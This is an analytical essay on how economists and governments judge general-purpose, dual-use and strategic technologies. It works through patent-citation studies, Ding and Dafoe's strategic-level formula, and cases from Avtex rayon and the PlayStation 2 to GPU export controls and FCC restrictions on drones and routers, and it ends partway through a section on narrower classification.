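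In *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, Hall and Trajtenberg (2004) used patent citations to look for general-purpose technologies. They took the 780 most-cited patents from nearly three million granted in the United States between 1967 and 1999. Chemical patents ranked highest on generality alone, which most economists would not have guessed. One reason may be that the American patent office divides chemistry into many classes, which makes citations from neighbouring branches of chemistry look like citations from distant fields, but the international classification gave a similar result.

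Hall and Trajtenberg then looked for patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on all three of these measures: their own generality, the generality of the patents that cited them, and how fast patenting grew in their class over the next five years. Twenty patents qualified, and 18 of them concerned information and communication technology, mainly software and online commerce. The other two were for absorbable surgical stitches and a process useful in papermaking and sewage treatment.

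They called the exercise "a qualified success". The qualification matters because computing dominated the fast-growing patent classes throughout the period, so a test that includes growth was likely to select computing patents. Some of that growth also occurred because semiconductor firms had begun to collect patents to protect themselves against lawsuits and to bargain in licensing deals.

In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They sorted American patents from the 1920s into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions, and counted how often patents granted between 1976 and 2002 cited them. The electrical patents had been more original than the others when new, but later patents cited them less often and from a narrower range of industries, and the citations declined sooner. Moser and Nicholas concluded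 that electricity did not qualify as a general-purpose technology and that chemistry had at least as good a claim.

Kander and colleagues reply that inventors stop citing an idea once it becomes common knowledge. Washing machine patents, for example, do not cite the dynamo. Bekar and colleagues add that many of the most important changes, such as new factory layouts, never appeared in patents. They also question how the patents were sorted. One of the most general patents in the sample was for an electrical contact, but Moser and Nicholas stressed that its novelty was chemical, a silver-copper alloy that resisted heat and arcing.

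These replies are convincing about electricity, but they weaken the index as a whole. If inventors stop citing a technology because it is everywhere, a low score might mean that the technology is either narrow or universal. Petralia (2018) likewise concludes from the patent literature that either no technology meets the theory's criteria or the measures cannot identify the ones that do. High scores are not conclusive either. Researchers have used patents to argue that nanotechnology is general-purpose, but Ding's book treats the excitement about nanotechnology two decades ago as a reason to be humble about such forecasts.

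Kander and colleagues used Swedish industrial statistics from 1915 to 1987 to test whether industries got more output from each unit of energy as they used more electricity. Part of any such gain is an accounting effect, because the energy lost in turning fuel into electricity counts against the power station, not the factory. To remove this effect, they recalculated the figures as if each industry had burned the fuel to make its own electricity. The gains persisted in machinery and chemicals, which used electricity for many different tasks. This is better evidence than patent citations that electricity changed how its users worked, though it comes from one country and concerns only energy.

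### Six technologies against the criteria

Without a reliable measure, most writers judge each technology by its history.

| | Keeps improving | Used across most sectors | Prompts inventions among users | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Yes | Yes: mines, mills, railways, ships | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computer | Yes | Yes, though not in 1950 | Yes | Yes |
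| Aircraft engines | Yes | No: mainly aircraft | Yes, mostly in aviation and transport | Disputed |
| Nuclear fission | Yes, but slowly | No: mainly power, weapons and ships | Few outside the nuclear industry | Disputed |
| Electric cars | Yes | Many sectors, but for one purpose | Some | Usually not |

A technology can become general-purpose over time, as the computer did. Bekar and colleagues think the computer clearly wasn't general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, with no obvious date for the change. A technology's early uses can also be a poor guide to its later importance. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding notes that electricity's first applications included lighting, but its largest effects on productivity came much later, from factories and appliances. A government that wants to identify a general-purpose technology early therefore has to judge it before its most important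 uses exist.

According to Ding and Dafoe, aircraft engines kept improving and depended on advances in other technologies, but they had too few uses to count as a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe also note that people speak of the computerisation of the armed forces but have no similar word for what aircraft engines did. Ruttan nevertheless includes aircraft in his list of six general-purpose technologies.

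This disagreement comes partly from two readings of "pervasive". Bekar and colleagues give a narrow definition, which requires many different uses across most of the economy, and a wider one, which requires only that most of the economy use the technology, even for a single purpose. They prefer the wider definition, which includes railways, motor vehicles and aeroplanes because nearly every industry needs transport.

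Ruttan also counts nuclear energy as general-purpose, which is harder to defend. Every sector can use the electricity from a nuclear power station, but a coal-fired station could supply the same electricity. Bekar and colleagues treat the steam turbine similarly, as a complement to electricity rather than part of it. Fission's other main uses, in weapons and in propelling submarines and other ships, are too few to make it pervasive.

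Ding excludes electric cars because they have only one use, transport. To compare two technologies, he suggests asking which changes the other more. Advances in AI are changing how companies make and use electric cars, while better electric cars do little for AI. This test shows which technology is more general, but not whether either is general enough to count as general-purpose. Motor vehicles as a whole qualify under the wider definition, but the case for electric cars alone is still weak because petrol cars can do most of the same jobs.

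### Is the category worth having?

Such disputes have led some historians to doubt the whole concept of a general-purpose technology. In a chapter of *A great leap forward* (2011), the economic historian Alexander Field argues that having many uses is a poor guide to importance. The felt-tipped pen has many uses but changed very little, whereas the cotton gin had large effects just by separating cotton fibre from seed. Field also doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to share a category. He accuses theorists of getting the history wrong, because engineers had been developing the dynamo for decades before the steam turbine made commercial electric power possible.

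Bekar and colleagues accept the point about the cotton gin, since their theory does not say that only general-purpose technologies matter. They exclude the felt-tipped pen by a further criterion, that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. Other pens can replace a felt-tipped pen, but a computer cannot run without electricity. They largely concede the historical argument, and now describe electricity as a body of knowledge about generating and distributing power. This knowledge grew over centuries, so no single machine was the decisive invention.

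The rule about substitutes also has difficulties. University of Warwick's *Economic Impacts of Deployments of Major Infrastructure* points out that gas and electricity companies competed hard for British households in the 1930s, so electricity did have a substitute for some purposes. Bekar and colleagues can reasonably answer that gas could heat a kitchen but not power a radio. But that makes the rule less clear, because it then depends on how many uses have substitutes and how good those substitutes are.

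They acknowledge that all technologies lie on a scale from very specific to very general, and that their term is a label for one end of it. Economists likewise distinguish monopoly from competition, although no particular number of firms separates the two. The comparison is fair, but economists can count firms, whereas writers on general-purpose technologies do not agree even roughly on how many there have been. Some recognise two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list 24 in all of history. Ding gives the usual big three as steam, electricity and the computer, but bases his own historical case studies on cheap iron, machine tools and the computer.

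Bekar and colleagues argue that historians can prove a technology is general-purpose but usually cannot prove it is not, since further research might always turn up new uses. This weakens their case. If evidence can add technologies to the category but seldom remove them, the category is likely to fill up with whatever is fashionable. They allow exceptions when someone can list all of a technology's uses, as with felt-tipped pens. The same approach would work for nuclear fission, whose uses are well known.

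Field's objections are strongest against using the label to predict that a technology will bring a surge of growth. The label is more useful for raising practical questions, such as whether a technology's benefits depend on complementary innovation. If they do, buying the latest version will not be enough, and it matters how many engineers and firms can adapt it. These questions are worth asking about aircraft or machine tools even if nobody settles whether they count as general-purpose.

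### How the two properties are related

Ding and Dafoe remark in a footnote that all general-purpose technologies are dual-use, but not all dual-use technologies are general-purpose. The gas centrifuge, for example, is dual-use but never spread through the wider economy.

The first half does not follow from the three criteria. They require that most sectors use a technology, and the armed forces could in principle be an exception. In practice this is unlikely, because armies, like civilians, move goods, treat the sick, repair machines, send messages and keep records. A technology that is useful in most civilian sectors will almost certainly help with some of these tasks, even if it never becomes part of a weapon.

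There is no obvious historical example of a general-purpose technology without military uses. Steam engines powered warships and troop trains. Ding and Dafoe show that armed forces used electricity for communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons. The older technologies on Bekar and colleagues' wider list also had military uses. Three-masted sailing ships were used to carry freight and fight battles, and armies used printed maps and drill manuals.

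But the remark holds so easily because it uses "dual-use" in its weakest sense, in which any military application is enough. Electricity as a whole would fail the Wassenaar Arrangement's stricter test, however much armies depend on it. The same electricity can power a radar station or a bakery, so officials who want to keep a rival from improving its air defences have to control the radar equipment rather than the electricity.

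## What separates a strategic good from an ordinary one

Radar sets and electricity both have military uses, so an official who controls exports of radar sets but not of electricity cannot justify the difference by calling radar "dual-use". During the Cold War, officials usually justified such choices by calling the controlled goods "strategic", a word that had several meanings. The political scientist David Baldwin complained in *Economic Statecraft* (1985) that misunderstandings about the word were among the biggest obstacles to sensible debate about using trade as a tool of foreign policy.

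### Useful in war

In its simplest sense, "strategic" means useful in war. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in a 1958 textbook that a good is strategic only if someone can use it for war, convert it for war or process it into war goods.

American officials applied a similar test. *East-West Trade Trends*, a Foreign Operations Administration report to Congress from May 1954, called goods strategic if they would make "a significant contribution to the warmaking power of the Soviet bloc". The United States and its allies banned exports of some of these goods, limited the quantity of others, and monitored the rest in case controls were needed later. In 1990 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, still defended a similar standard, covering technologies that made an adversary's armed forces more effective, such as supercomputers and advanced sensors.

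A Cold War joke attributed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev mocks this test by calling buttons strategic because they hold up soldiers' trousers. There seems to be no first-hand record of Khrushchev saying it. It does not appear in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from September 1959, when he complained about trade restrictions to Douglas Dillon, an American under secretary of state. The closest documented remark dates from 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when Khrushchev sent for William Knox, an American businessman visiting Moscow. According to Time magazine, he criticised American limits on strategic exports and told Knox that even a lead pencil had a military use, because someone could draw a map with it.

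Almost everything passes this test, as the joke about buttons shows, and the label "dual-use" has the same problem. Some Americans in the 1950s accepted that conclusion and argued that even bicycles and typewriters were strategic, because anything that strengthened the Soviet economy also strengthened the Soviet armed forces. In both world wars, governments had ended up embargoing almost all goods, because very few are irrelevant to a country's ability to fight (Førland 1991, *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*).

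The 1954 report argued that this was right in wartime but wrong in peacetime, when Western countries also gained from trade. It acknowledged that there was no clear boundary, but held that few people would have trouble separating cobalt from butter, or a jet plane from a suit of clothes. Dillon took a similar line in 1959, when he told Khrushchev that less than a tenth of the American market was closed to the Soviet Union. He said that shoemaking machinery was available, even though soldiers need boots, but Khrushchev replied that he had not come to America to learn how to make shoes.

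Buttons stay off the list only because officials can use their judgement about what "significant" means. The word also makes the test depend on how much a good contributes to an army, when it should depend on how much of that good an embargo would take away. The contribution of buttons is not small, since soldiers need them to fasten their uniforms. But the Soviet Union could make its own, so a Western embargo would not have deprived its soldiers of any.

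### Hard to replace

One way to judge whether a good is strategic is to ask how easily a country could replace it. Theodore Osgood's 1957 doctoral thesis defined a good as strategic if it had no readily available substitute and buyers would go on buying almost as much of it when the price rose. Baldwin later took up this definition, and Ding and Dafoe quote it.

Førland describes a related definition, based on the economics of trade, in which a strategic good is one that a country needs for its strategy but is inefficient at making. Suppose a country would need 10,000 workers to make its own buttons, but only 2,000 to make goods it could trade for the same number of buttons abroad. Importing buttons frees 8,000 workers, and the government can put some of them to work making shells. Buttons would then be strategic for that country, while tanks would not be for a country that was good at making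 them.

Kierzkowski (1988), in *Strategic Trade, Embargoes, and Imperfect Competition*, works out when a country should worry about losing its supplies. If many firms around the world make a product and can expand at will, a country under embargo buys from someone else or makes the product itself. It can lose no more than it had gained from the trade, so giving up the trade in advance as a precaution would be foolish. The embargo does much more harm if one or two firms dominate the market and a replacement industry would take years to build.

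Services can be as hard to replace as goods. In 1982 the US government tried to stop the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, from fulfilling a contract to supply 21 compressors for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government told the subsidiary to deliver them anyway. The US government then ordered the parent company to cut off the technical data it had been sending by telephone and satellite. The subsidiary had no substitute for the data and came to a halt.

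The replacement test works well for buttons, but it covers only the harm from losing a supply. A country can also fall behind because its firms never enter an important industry, even if foreign suppliers keep selling to it.

### Hard to catch up with

In the 1980s, Paul Krugman and other economists developed strategic trade theory. They studied industries in which firms that start early are hard to overtake. A company that wants to make large passenger jets has to spend heavily before it sells one, and its established competitors have already learned how to build theirs cheaply. The few firms that survive can charge higher prices and earn larger profits than they could with more competition, and governments want those firms to be domestic. The economists also looked for industries whose advances help other domestic firms.

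According to Ding and Dafoe, these theorists mostly ignored military effects and rarely separated the difficulty of entering an industry from its benefits to other industries. The distinction matters because a government might help one company through its early losses in an industry that is hard to enter, but would want many companies to adopt a technology that is valuable mainly for its effects on other industries.

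### Ding and Dafoe's formula

Ding and Dafoe bring these ideas together in a formula:

*strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation*

*Importance* is how much an asset contributes to a country's economy or armed forces. *Externality* is how far the asset's costs and benefits fall on others. *Nationalisation* is the degree to which the externality favours one country over its rivals, and does not refer here to state ownership.

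Buttons score close to zero because of the second term. An army's purchasing officers can buy them from many suppliers without involving the head of government. Ding and Dafoe note that even nuclear weapons may score low if the state already takes all of their wider effects into account. The formula is meant to find assets that need more attention than lower-level decision-makers would give them, not to rank them by importance. But heads of government already pay close attention to nuclear weapons, and if they stopped, the externalities would presumably return. A low score could therefore mean either that an asset needs no high-level attention or that it already gets enough.

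Ding and Dafoe multiply the three terms because they regard all of them as necessary. If any term is zero, the product is zero. Adding the terms would let great importance make up for having no externality, and the result would be close to the old military test.

### Cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality that can make an asset strategic, and call them "logics".

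The *cumulative* logic applies when early investment makes it harder for others to catch up. This can happen because development is very expensive, costs fall as output grows, or workers learn mainly on the job. Private investors may not fund years of losses, even if the country would eventually gain. Aircraft engines are the main example. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, Chinese defence firms still lagged behind the leading engine makers despite government support. Stealth fighters are similar, because much of the knowledge needed to build them lies in how large organisations work together. A rival cannot get that knowledge by buying a licence, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

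In the *infrastructure* logic, an asset brings benefits across the economy or the armed forces, and whoever pays for it captures only some of them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described one example, underinvestment in general-purpose technologies. The same problem can arise inside a government. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s and initially led Britain, but it did not share its results with the air force. German radar detected British bombers raiding Germany within days of the outbreak of war, but nobody sent fighters to intercept them. The British had meanwhile built radar into a single air defence system, with standard reports on the number and course of enemy aircraft.

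A strategic good favours one country more when its benefits stay within that country. A railway mostly helps the country it runs through, whereas a basic advance in medicine soon spreads to other countries.

The *dependency* logic concerns essential goods with few suppliers and few substitutes, such as nitrates before the First World War. Platinum is another example, with Russia and South Africa producing about 90 per cent of the world's supply since 1990. The supplier can also be domestic, since a country's only factory for some component could burn down. A shortage does not always help a rival. If a natural disaster cut off oil to two countries at war and hurt them equally, neither would gain an advantage over the other.

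An asset can involve more than one strategic logic, and these logics can favor different decisions. When Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster ships with a longer range against reliance on imported fuel.

### Six assets scored

Ding and Dafoe score most of their examples as 0 or 1, which they call a simplification, since all three terms vary by degree. The decimals below are illustrative guesses on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the last column adds the terms instead of multiplying them.

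| | Importance | Externality | Nationalisation | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewing technology | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.15 |
| Machine guns | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.35 |
| Wheat | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.45 |
| Basic science | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.85 |
| Aircraft engines | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 2.40 |
| Computer chips | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.70 |

A new brewing technique may become cheaper with experience, so that latecomers struggle to compete. This is a barrier to entry, but the size of a country's brewing industry has little effect on its power. Machine guns and wheat are important, but both are easy to obtain.

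Published basic science has large externalities, but rivals can read the same journals. Ding and Dafoe think such research may still deserve government money because of its absolute benefits, even though it gives no country much of an advantage over the others. Multiplying the factors that make a good strategic gives basic science about 6 per cent of the score of computer chips, whereas adding them would give it more than two-thirds.

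Computer chips score high because all three logics apply to them. Few firms can afford to develop and make the best ones. Better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots. A small group of factories supplies both weapons makers and civilian industries. Most chips go into civilian products, yet they score far higher than the machine gun, which is purely a weapon.

These scores hold only for a particular country at a particular time. If a country bought nearly all its wheat from one hostile neighbour, its externality and nationalisation scores for wheat might both be 0.8. The product of the three terms would then be 0.58, higher than the score for aircraft engines. The formula cannot settle disagreements about the scores, but it shows which of the three terms is in dispute.

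### American fears of Japan

To see whether the formula would have helped in practice, Ding and Dafoe looked back at the 1980s and early 1990s, when Japanese firms were challenging American ones in advanced industries. American agencies, academics and industry associations published dozens of lists of "critical technologies". From 1989 to 1992 the Defense Department drew up a yearly list based on what would keep American weapons superior. The government also set up a National Critical Technologies Panel in 1990, but published no criteria and left the choice to 13 people from government and industry.

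Ding and Dafoe looked for two kinds of mistake: *false positives*, in which Americans treated something as strategic that the formula would have excluded, and *false negatives*, in which they overlooked something that the formula would have included.

Broad statistical categories can make ordinary goods look strategic. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported a trade deficit of $2.6 billion in high-tech industries, which led to a series of new councils and commissions. But the department had counted everything those industries made, including scales and cash registers, which it classed with office and computing machines. When analysts counted only high-tech products, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

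The US government made a more expensive mistake with machine tools, which cut and shape metal and other hard materials. Also in 1986, it designated the whole industry as strategic and negotiated five-year limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Ding and Dafoe argue that concern for weapons production was the main reason, since the American industry was too fragmented to lobby well. Many of these tools were standard models that several countries made. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain would have made the United States less dependent on Japan, but the import limits held them back. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have concentrated on the few types that Japan did dominate, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

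The false negatives included a dependence on one American factory for the rayon used in rockets. Military software is a more complicated case. By the mid-1980s, the armed forces' weapons systems used about 400 programming languages and variants, and software problems were delaying weapons and sometimes getting them canceled. The Defense Department responded by promoting a standard language called Ada, but the budget of the office responsible for spreading it peaked at $7 million. The services also resisted. When officials called contractors together to enforce common standards, the Air Force sent nobody, although it was developing a fighter with one of the most complex software systems of the time.

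Ding and Dafoe's claim that the military overlooked software's value as infrastructure is only partly fair. The Defense Department had listed software among its 20 critical technologies, and it created Ada to try to solve the very coordination problem that their theory describes. But Ada separated military programming from commercial programming, which was advancing faster, and one Pentagon executive later admitted that adopting almost any existing language would have been better. Money, rivalry between the services and a poor choice of remedy seem to have contributed as much to the failure as overlooking software's value did.

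The Americans got some decisions right without the formula. They protected supercomputers more actively than steel, although the market for steel was much larger. Experience with one generation of supercomputers helped firms build the next, whereas steelmaking methods had become standardised and spread easily. By 1993 American firms had 85 per cent of the European public-sector supercomputer market.

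This is a fairly weak test of the formula, because Ding and Dafoe chose the examples and judged them with hindsight, using their own criteria. They point out that false positives are easy to find, since industries and politicians like to call things strategic, and that false negatives are a harder test. The strongest evidence comes from machine tools, where the policy probably undermined its aim of reducing dependence. Even that mistake may not have mattered much, because Japan's economic troubles weakened its machine-tool makers anyway.

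### Limits of the formula

Ding and Dafoe expect a state that identifies strategic assets better to become richer and more powerful, other things being equal. But they accept that nobody can fully test this, because many other things affect a country's wealth and power. They also do not claim that their framework can resolve debates about what is strategic.

The formula also doesn't specify how broadly to define an asset. "Machine tools" and "machines for grinding ceramics" get different scores, and so might a whole industry and a single technique within it. American analysts made a related mistake when they treated biotechnology mainly as a medical industry, though its techniques could also help farming, chemicals and waste management. An official has to choose a definition before scoring the asset, and an interest group will often prefer the broadest definition that includes its own products.

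Whether a good is strategic also depends on the state's goals. Ding and Dafoe consider a great power that wants to be richer and militarily stronger than its rivals. They suggest that a film industry like Hollywood could be strategic for a state that relied mainly on cultural influence. They also expect other strategic logics to emerge. One candidate is the risk that an adversary tampers with a component or data set before delivering it, which does damage without interrupting supply.

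Even with a correct score, a government still has to decide what to do. Subsidies can go to the companies with the best lobbyists, drive out private investment or pay for projects that run far over budget. Ding and Dafoe warn that such failures could outweigh the benefit of correcting the original problem.

### What follows for consumer goods

A household appliance can be technically advanced, earn its makers billions and sell in every country without being strategic. If the benefits go mainly to the people who buy and sell it, and several countries can make it, its market price already reflects most of its value, and no rival gains much from owning more of it. Cash registers, for example, counted as high technology in American statistics but gave their makers no lasting lead.

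A product sold to households can still be strategic in this sense. Most users of digital social networks are private individuals, and very few are soldiers, but Ding and Dafoe list these networks as economically strategic since 2000 because each new user makes a network more useful to the others and harder for a newcomer to displace.

A product can also become more or less strategic without changing much itself. Uranium ore became far more important after the invention of nuclear weapons, and some countries may have had reason to worry about their supply until prospectors found that it was plentiful and widespread. Steel lost much of its strategic character as production methods became standard around the world, even though demand continued. Chips have so far remained strategic because manufacturers keep improving them, which makes it hard for latecomers to catch up. A cheap, simple product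 can become strategic if all but one of its suppliers go out of business.

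## Consumer products that became security matters

Rayon, a cheap fibre made from wood pulp, became strategic once only one factory could supply a particular grade of it. Other consumer goods have become security matters because they or their parts are useful in weapons, because they depend on the same material or factory as a weapon, or because they could give a foreign government data about their users or a way into users' networks. Small drones have raised all three concerns.

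### One factory for clothing and rockets

Avtex Fibers, which ran a plant in Front Royal, Virginia, made rayon for fabric and for the cord that reinforces car tyres, according to *American Viscose Corporation*, a page on the collectors' site hobbyDB. It also made a long-fibre rayon used in the heat-resistant lining of rocket nozzles and in heat shields for re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Linke (1996), in *Managing Crises in Defense Industry*, reports that this grade made up less than a tenth of the plant's output. But the plant had to run at full capacity to make it at all, so missile programmes depended on a business that mostly served other customers.

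In late October 1988 Avtex announced it was closing, and production stopped on 3 November. State agencies had repeatedly cited the plant for safety and environmental problems that the company lacked the money to fix. Company officials blamed foreign competition, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Avtex, Maker of Fiber for Shuttle, to Reopen Plant".

No other supplier had approval to provide the rayon fibre. NASA had enough for the space shuttle until the end of 1989, but stocks for the Standard missile would last only until February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Avtex Defense Supply Firm Stops Operations*. The rayon was hard to replace mainly because nobody had yet proved that anything else was safe to use. Industry experts thought an acrylic yarn would work at least as well, but the rocket maker Morton Thiokol expected the switch to require at least two years of testing.

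The government had to act quickly because liquid wood pulp was hardening inside the machinery. NASA offered $7 million and asked in return for the rights to the fibre and what a spokesman called the "cookbook" for making it (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Later that month the rescue grew to $43 million, made up of $20 million from the Pentagon, $18 million from NASA and a shared emergency fund of $5 million (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

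Linke writes that private industry refused to invest or even place orders for fear of becoming liable for the pollution, but Avtex's chairman said when the plant reopened that aerospace companies had agreed to a long-term contract. Either way, the plant needed government money to stay open. Ding and Dafoe's formula is meant to identify this kind of dependency, since the missile programmes stood to lose far more than Avtex could recover in the price of its yarn.

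The fear was justified, but the rescue came in time, and the shortage does not seem to have grounded any rockets. A shortage of a different material, the oxidiser ammonium perchlorate, did delay a Titan launch in early 1989, after an explosion destroyed one of the country's two plants for making it.

Environmental problems closed the Avtex plant for good in November 1989, according to the Roanoke Times' *Avtex May House New Fiber Plant*, or in early 1990, according to Linke. Two former executives then planned to use a corner of the site to make polypropylene, a plastic used in disposable nappies. The rescue had at least given the government time to build up stocks and look for a second supplier. In 1997, NASA's next supplier, North American Rayon, stopped making the fibre too, and NASA relied on a stockpile while it tested replacements.

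### A games console and missile guidance

Sony's PlayStation 2 went on sale in Japan on 4 March 2000, and Sony shipped 1.4 million in the first month. According to *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000), Japan's trade ministry imposed export controls almost at once because the console used encryption, and added more in April because it believed the components could be adapted for weapons. A news agency report carried by Widescreen Review said it was the first games console to come under Japanese export control.

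Japanese newspapers explained that the PlayStation 2 could process high-quality images quickly, as missile guidance systems must. Officials apparently feared that a hostile state with missiles would use consoles to make up for its poor electronics. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, exporters needed a licence to ship more than $472 worth of goods with possible military uses. A PlayStation 2 cost $376, so a traveller could take one out of Japan but needed government permission to take two, and risked up to five years in prison without it.

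The ministry relaxed its procedures within days of the newspapers reporting the story. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* reprinted a remark by the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product". Yet the ministry had controlled it under the heading of "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons", so the same phrase, at least in translation, justified both decisions. The phrase meant only that the console had many uses, and was unrelated to the economists' idea of a general-purpose technology.

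There is no well-documented case of a PlayStation 2 guiding a missile. Japan's export controls would have done little to prevent one, because Sony expected to get its export permit and planned to sell the console in America and Europe that autumn. A foreign government could then have bought it in a shop. Sony's spokesman also argued that competitors were catching up, so the rules would eventually need review. Sony had an interest in saying so, but Microsoft was already planning its own console for 2001, and Japan could not have kept this kind of processing power scarce for long.

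### Gaming cards and artificial intelligence

Gaming graphics cards are built around GPUs, the type of chip developers also use to train AI models. In October 2023 the US government tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and the new rules covered Nvidia's best gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090. The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China* reported this from one of the company's securities filings.

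The US government's stated concern was advanced AI, not games. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), advanced AI could improve military planning, logistics, radar and jamming. The rules set separate limits on a chip's total performance and its performance relative to its size. They also dropped an earlier criterion based on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips.

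Dropping that criterion probably explains why a gaming card came under the rules. Data-centre chips need fast connections because thousands of them work together, whereas a gaming card usually works alone, so testing for connection speed separated the two fairly well. Rules based only on calculation could not distinguish a powerful enough gaming card from a data-centre chip.

American officials tried to spare ordinary customers by exempting chips in consumer applications. For a few high-end gaming chips, exporters only had to notify the government before a sale, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether it could go ahead or needed a licence.

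It is hard to say whether the fear was justified. A laboratory that trained a military model on gaming cards would have little reason to announce it. If no laboratory did so, the rules might have prevented it, or the cards might never have been much use for it.

A fixed limit also catches more products as technology improves. TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China* predicted that Nvidia's next generation of high-end gaming cards would stay out of China as well. Gamers want faster cards every couple of years, so ordinary improvements can push a consumer product over a limit that officials chose with data centres in mind.

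### Camera drones

Fears that consumer products would be put to military use came true with small drones. Timm (2026) writes in *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* that the armed group Islamic State used some in Iraq and Syria, but that their use grew enormously after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A camera drone hovers steadily, sends back live video and is cheap enough to lose, which makes it useful to soldiers as well as wedding photographers. Soldiers used these drones to find targets and correct artillery fire, and many of the drones could also carry a grenade.

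China is home to DJI, the best-known maker of camera drones. In 2023 the Chinese government began to require licences for exports of certain drones and parts, including some consumer models. It also banned companies from exporting any other civilian drone for military use, so the legality of exporting those drones depended on their intended use.

American restrictions, by contrast, keep foreign drones out. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale in the United States, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider too risky. In December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components. New models could no longer get approval, though shops could still sell models already approved. Converge Digest cites concerns about surveillance, data theft and possible attacks on mass gatherings such as the 2026 World Cup.

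The first version of the list covered far more than the Pentagon considered dangerous, including toys. In June 2026 the FCC (2026) removed "toy drones", which it defined with twelve conditions. A toy drone may weigh no more than 150 grams and fly for no more than ten minutes. It must also have no camera, satellite navigation or internet connection, so it lacks nearly all the features people buy camera drones for.

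In July the FCC (2026) proposed to stop imports and sales of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved. A drone would qualify if it met any of seven criteria. Some of these are plausibly military, such as a design intended to carry weapons or other defence equipment. Others are a take-off weight of at least 55 pounds (25 kilograms), a thermal camera, the ability to spray pesticide, or a laser sensor that measures distance (LiDAR). Drones built for synchronised light shows would also qualify, because flying in formation resembles the swarming that could overwhelm air defences.

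A proposed FCC rule would restrict drones based on what they can do, regardless of who flies them, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). Thermal cameras help rescuers find missing people and surveyors find damp roofs, and some hobby drones use LiDAR to avoid trees. The law firm Pillsbury calls the rule's definition "extremely broad". According to The Next Web's *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (2026), the rule would remove consumer models such as the DJI Mini 5 Pro from sale, though existing owners could keep flying them. DJI called the plan a "total reversal". The rule was still a proposal at the start of December 2026.

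The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that small drones can be weapons, but it does not justify every part of the American policy. The FCC argues, for instance, that heavy drones could be used in a significant attack on the United States, yet the proposal exempts American-made drones of the same weight, which could be used the same way. The exemption makes more sense if the concern is reliance on Chinese factories, or what a foreign manufacturer could do with the data its drones collect.

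### Home routers

In March 2026 the FCC added foreign-made home routers to the Covered List. A router passes data between the devices in a house and the internet. It can pose a security risk even without a military use, because a hacker who controls one may be able to watch its traffic or make an attack on someone else seem to come from an ordinary household. Connected cars and social apps raise similar worries, since they collect data on where people go and whom they know.

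According to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the security agencies pointed to hackers who had exploited flaws in consumer routers, including in the Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. American officials attribute these campaigns to China.

That evidence shows that home routers can be a security problem, but it is weaker support for a rule based on where they are made. Hackers can exploit a careless design wherever the router is assembled. The rule also covers routers designed by American engineers and made in an allied country, although Morrison Foerster says that observers widely understand China to be the target. The case for the rule is stronger if the fear is that a manufacturer will build in a backdoor, on its own or on its government's orders, but the attacks cited did not depend on one.

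### Why most products never become security matters

These products had little in common commercially. Rayon was an old material, the PlayStation 2 was the newest console on the market, and home routers are devices that most owners rarely think about. But each had one feature that mattered in a rivalry between states and that buyers and sellers had little reason to consider, such as a graphics card's ability to help train a military AI model.

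Most household goods have no feature that makes them a security matter. A toaster's heating element cannot help guide a missile, factories in many countries can make toasters, and a toaster has no access to its owner's messages. If a manufacturer added a microphone and an internet connection, the toaster would raise some of the same questions as a router, even though its basic function would not change.

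Government lists are a better guide to how often consumer products become security matters than five examples that are well known because governments intervened. By August 2026 the FCC had listed four categories of foreign-made product: drones, home routers, power inverters and advanced robots. America's consumer safety regulator monitors thousands of types of product. Badgi (2026), in *The FCC Covered List*, observes that the FCC's list has expanded from specific high-risk suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology. As more household goods connect to the internet, more of them could be added.

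### Classifying a part, a performance level or a user

Officials who restrict a whole category often have to narrow it later. The FCC exempted some drones within about two weeks of listing them all, and exempted toy drones five months after that. The Pentagon revised the definition of power inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes use, within weeks. These corrections suggest that "drone" and "inverter" were too broad as categories. Governments have three narrower options, each with a weakness.

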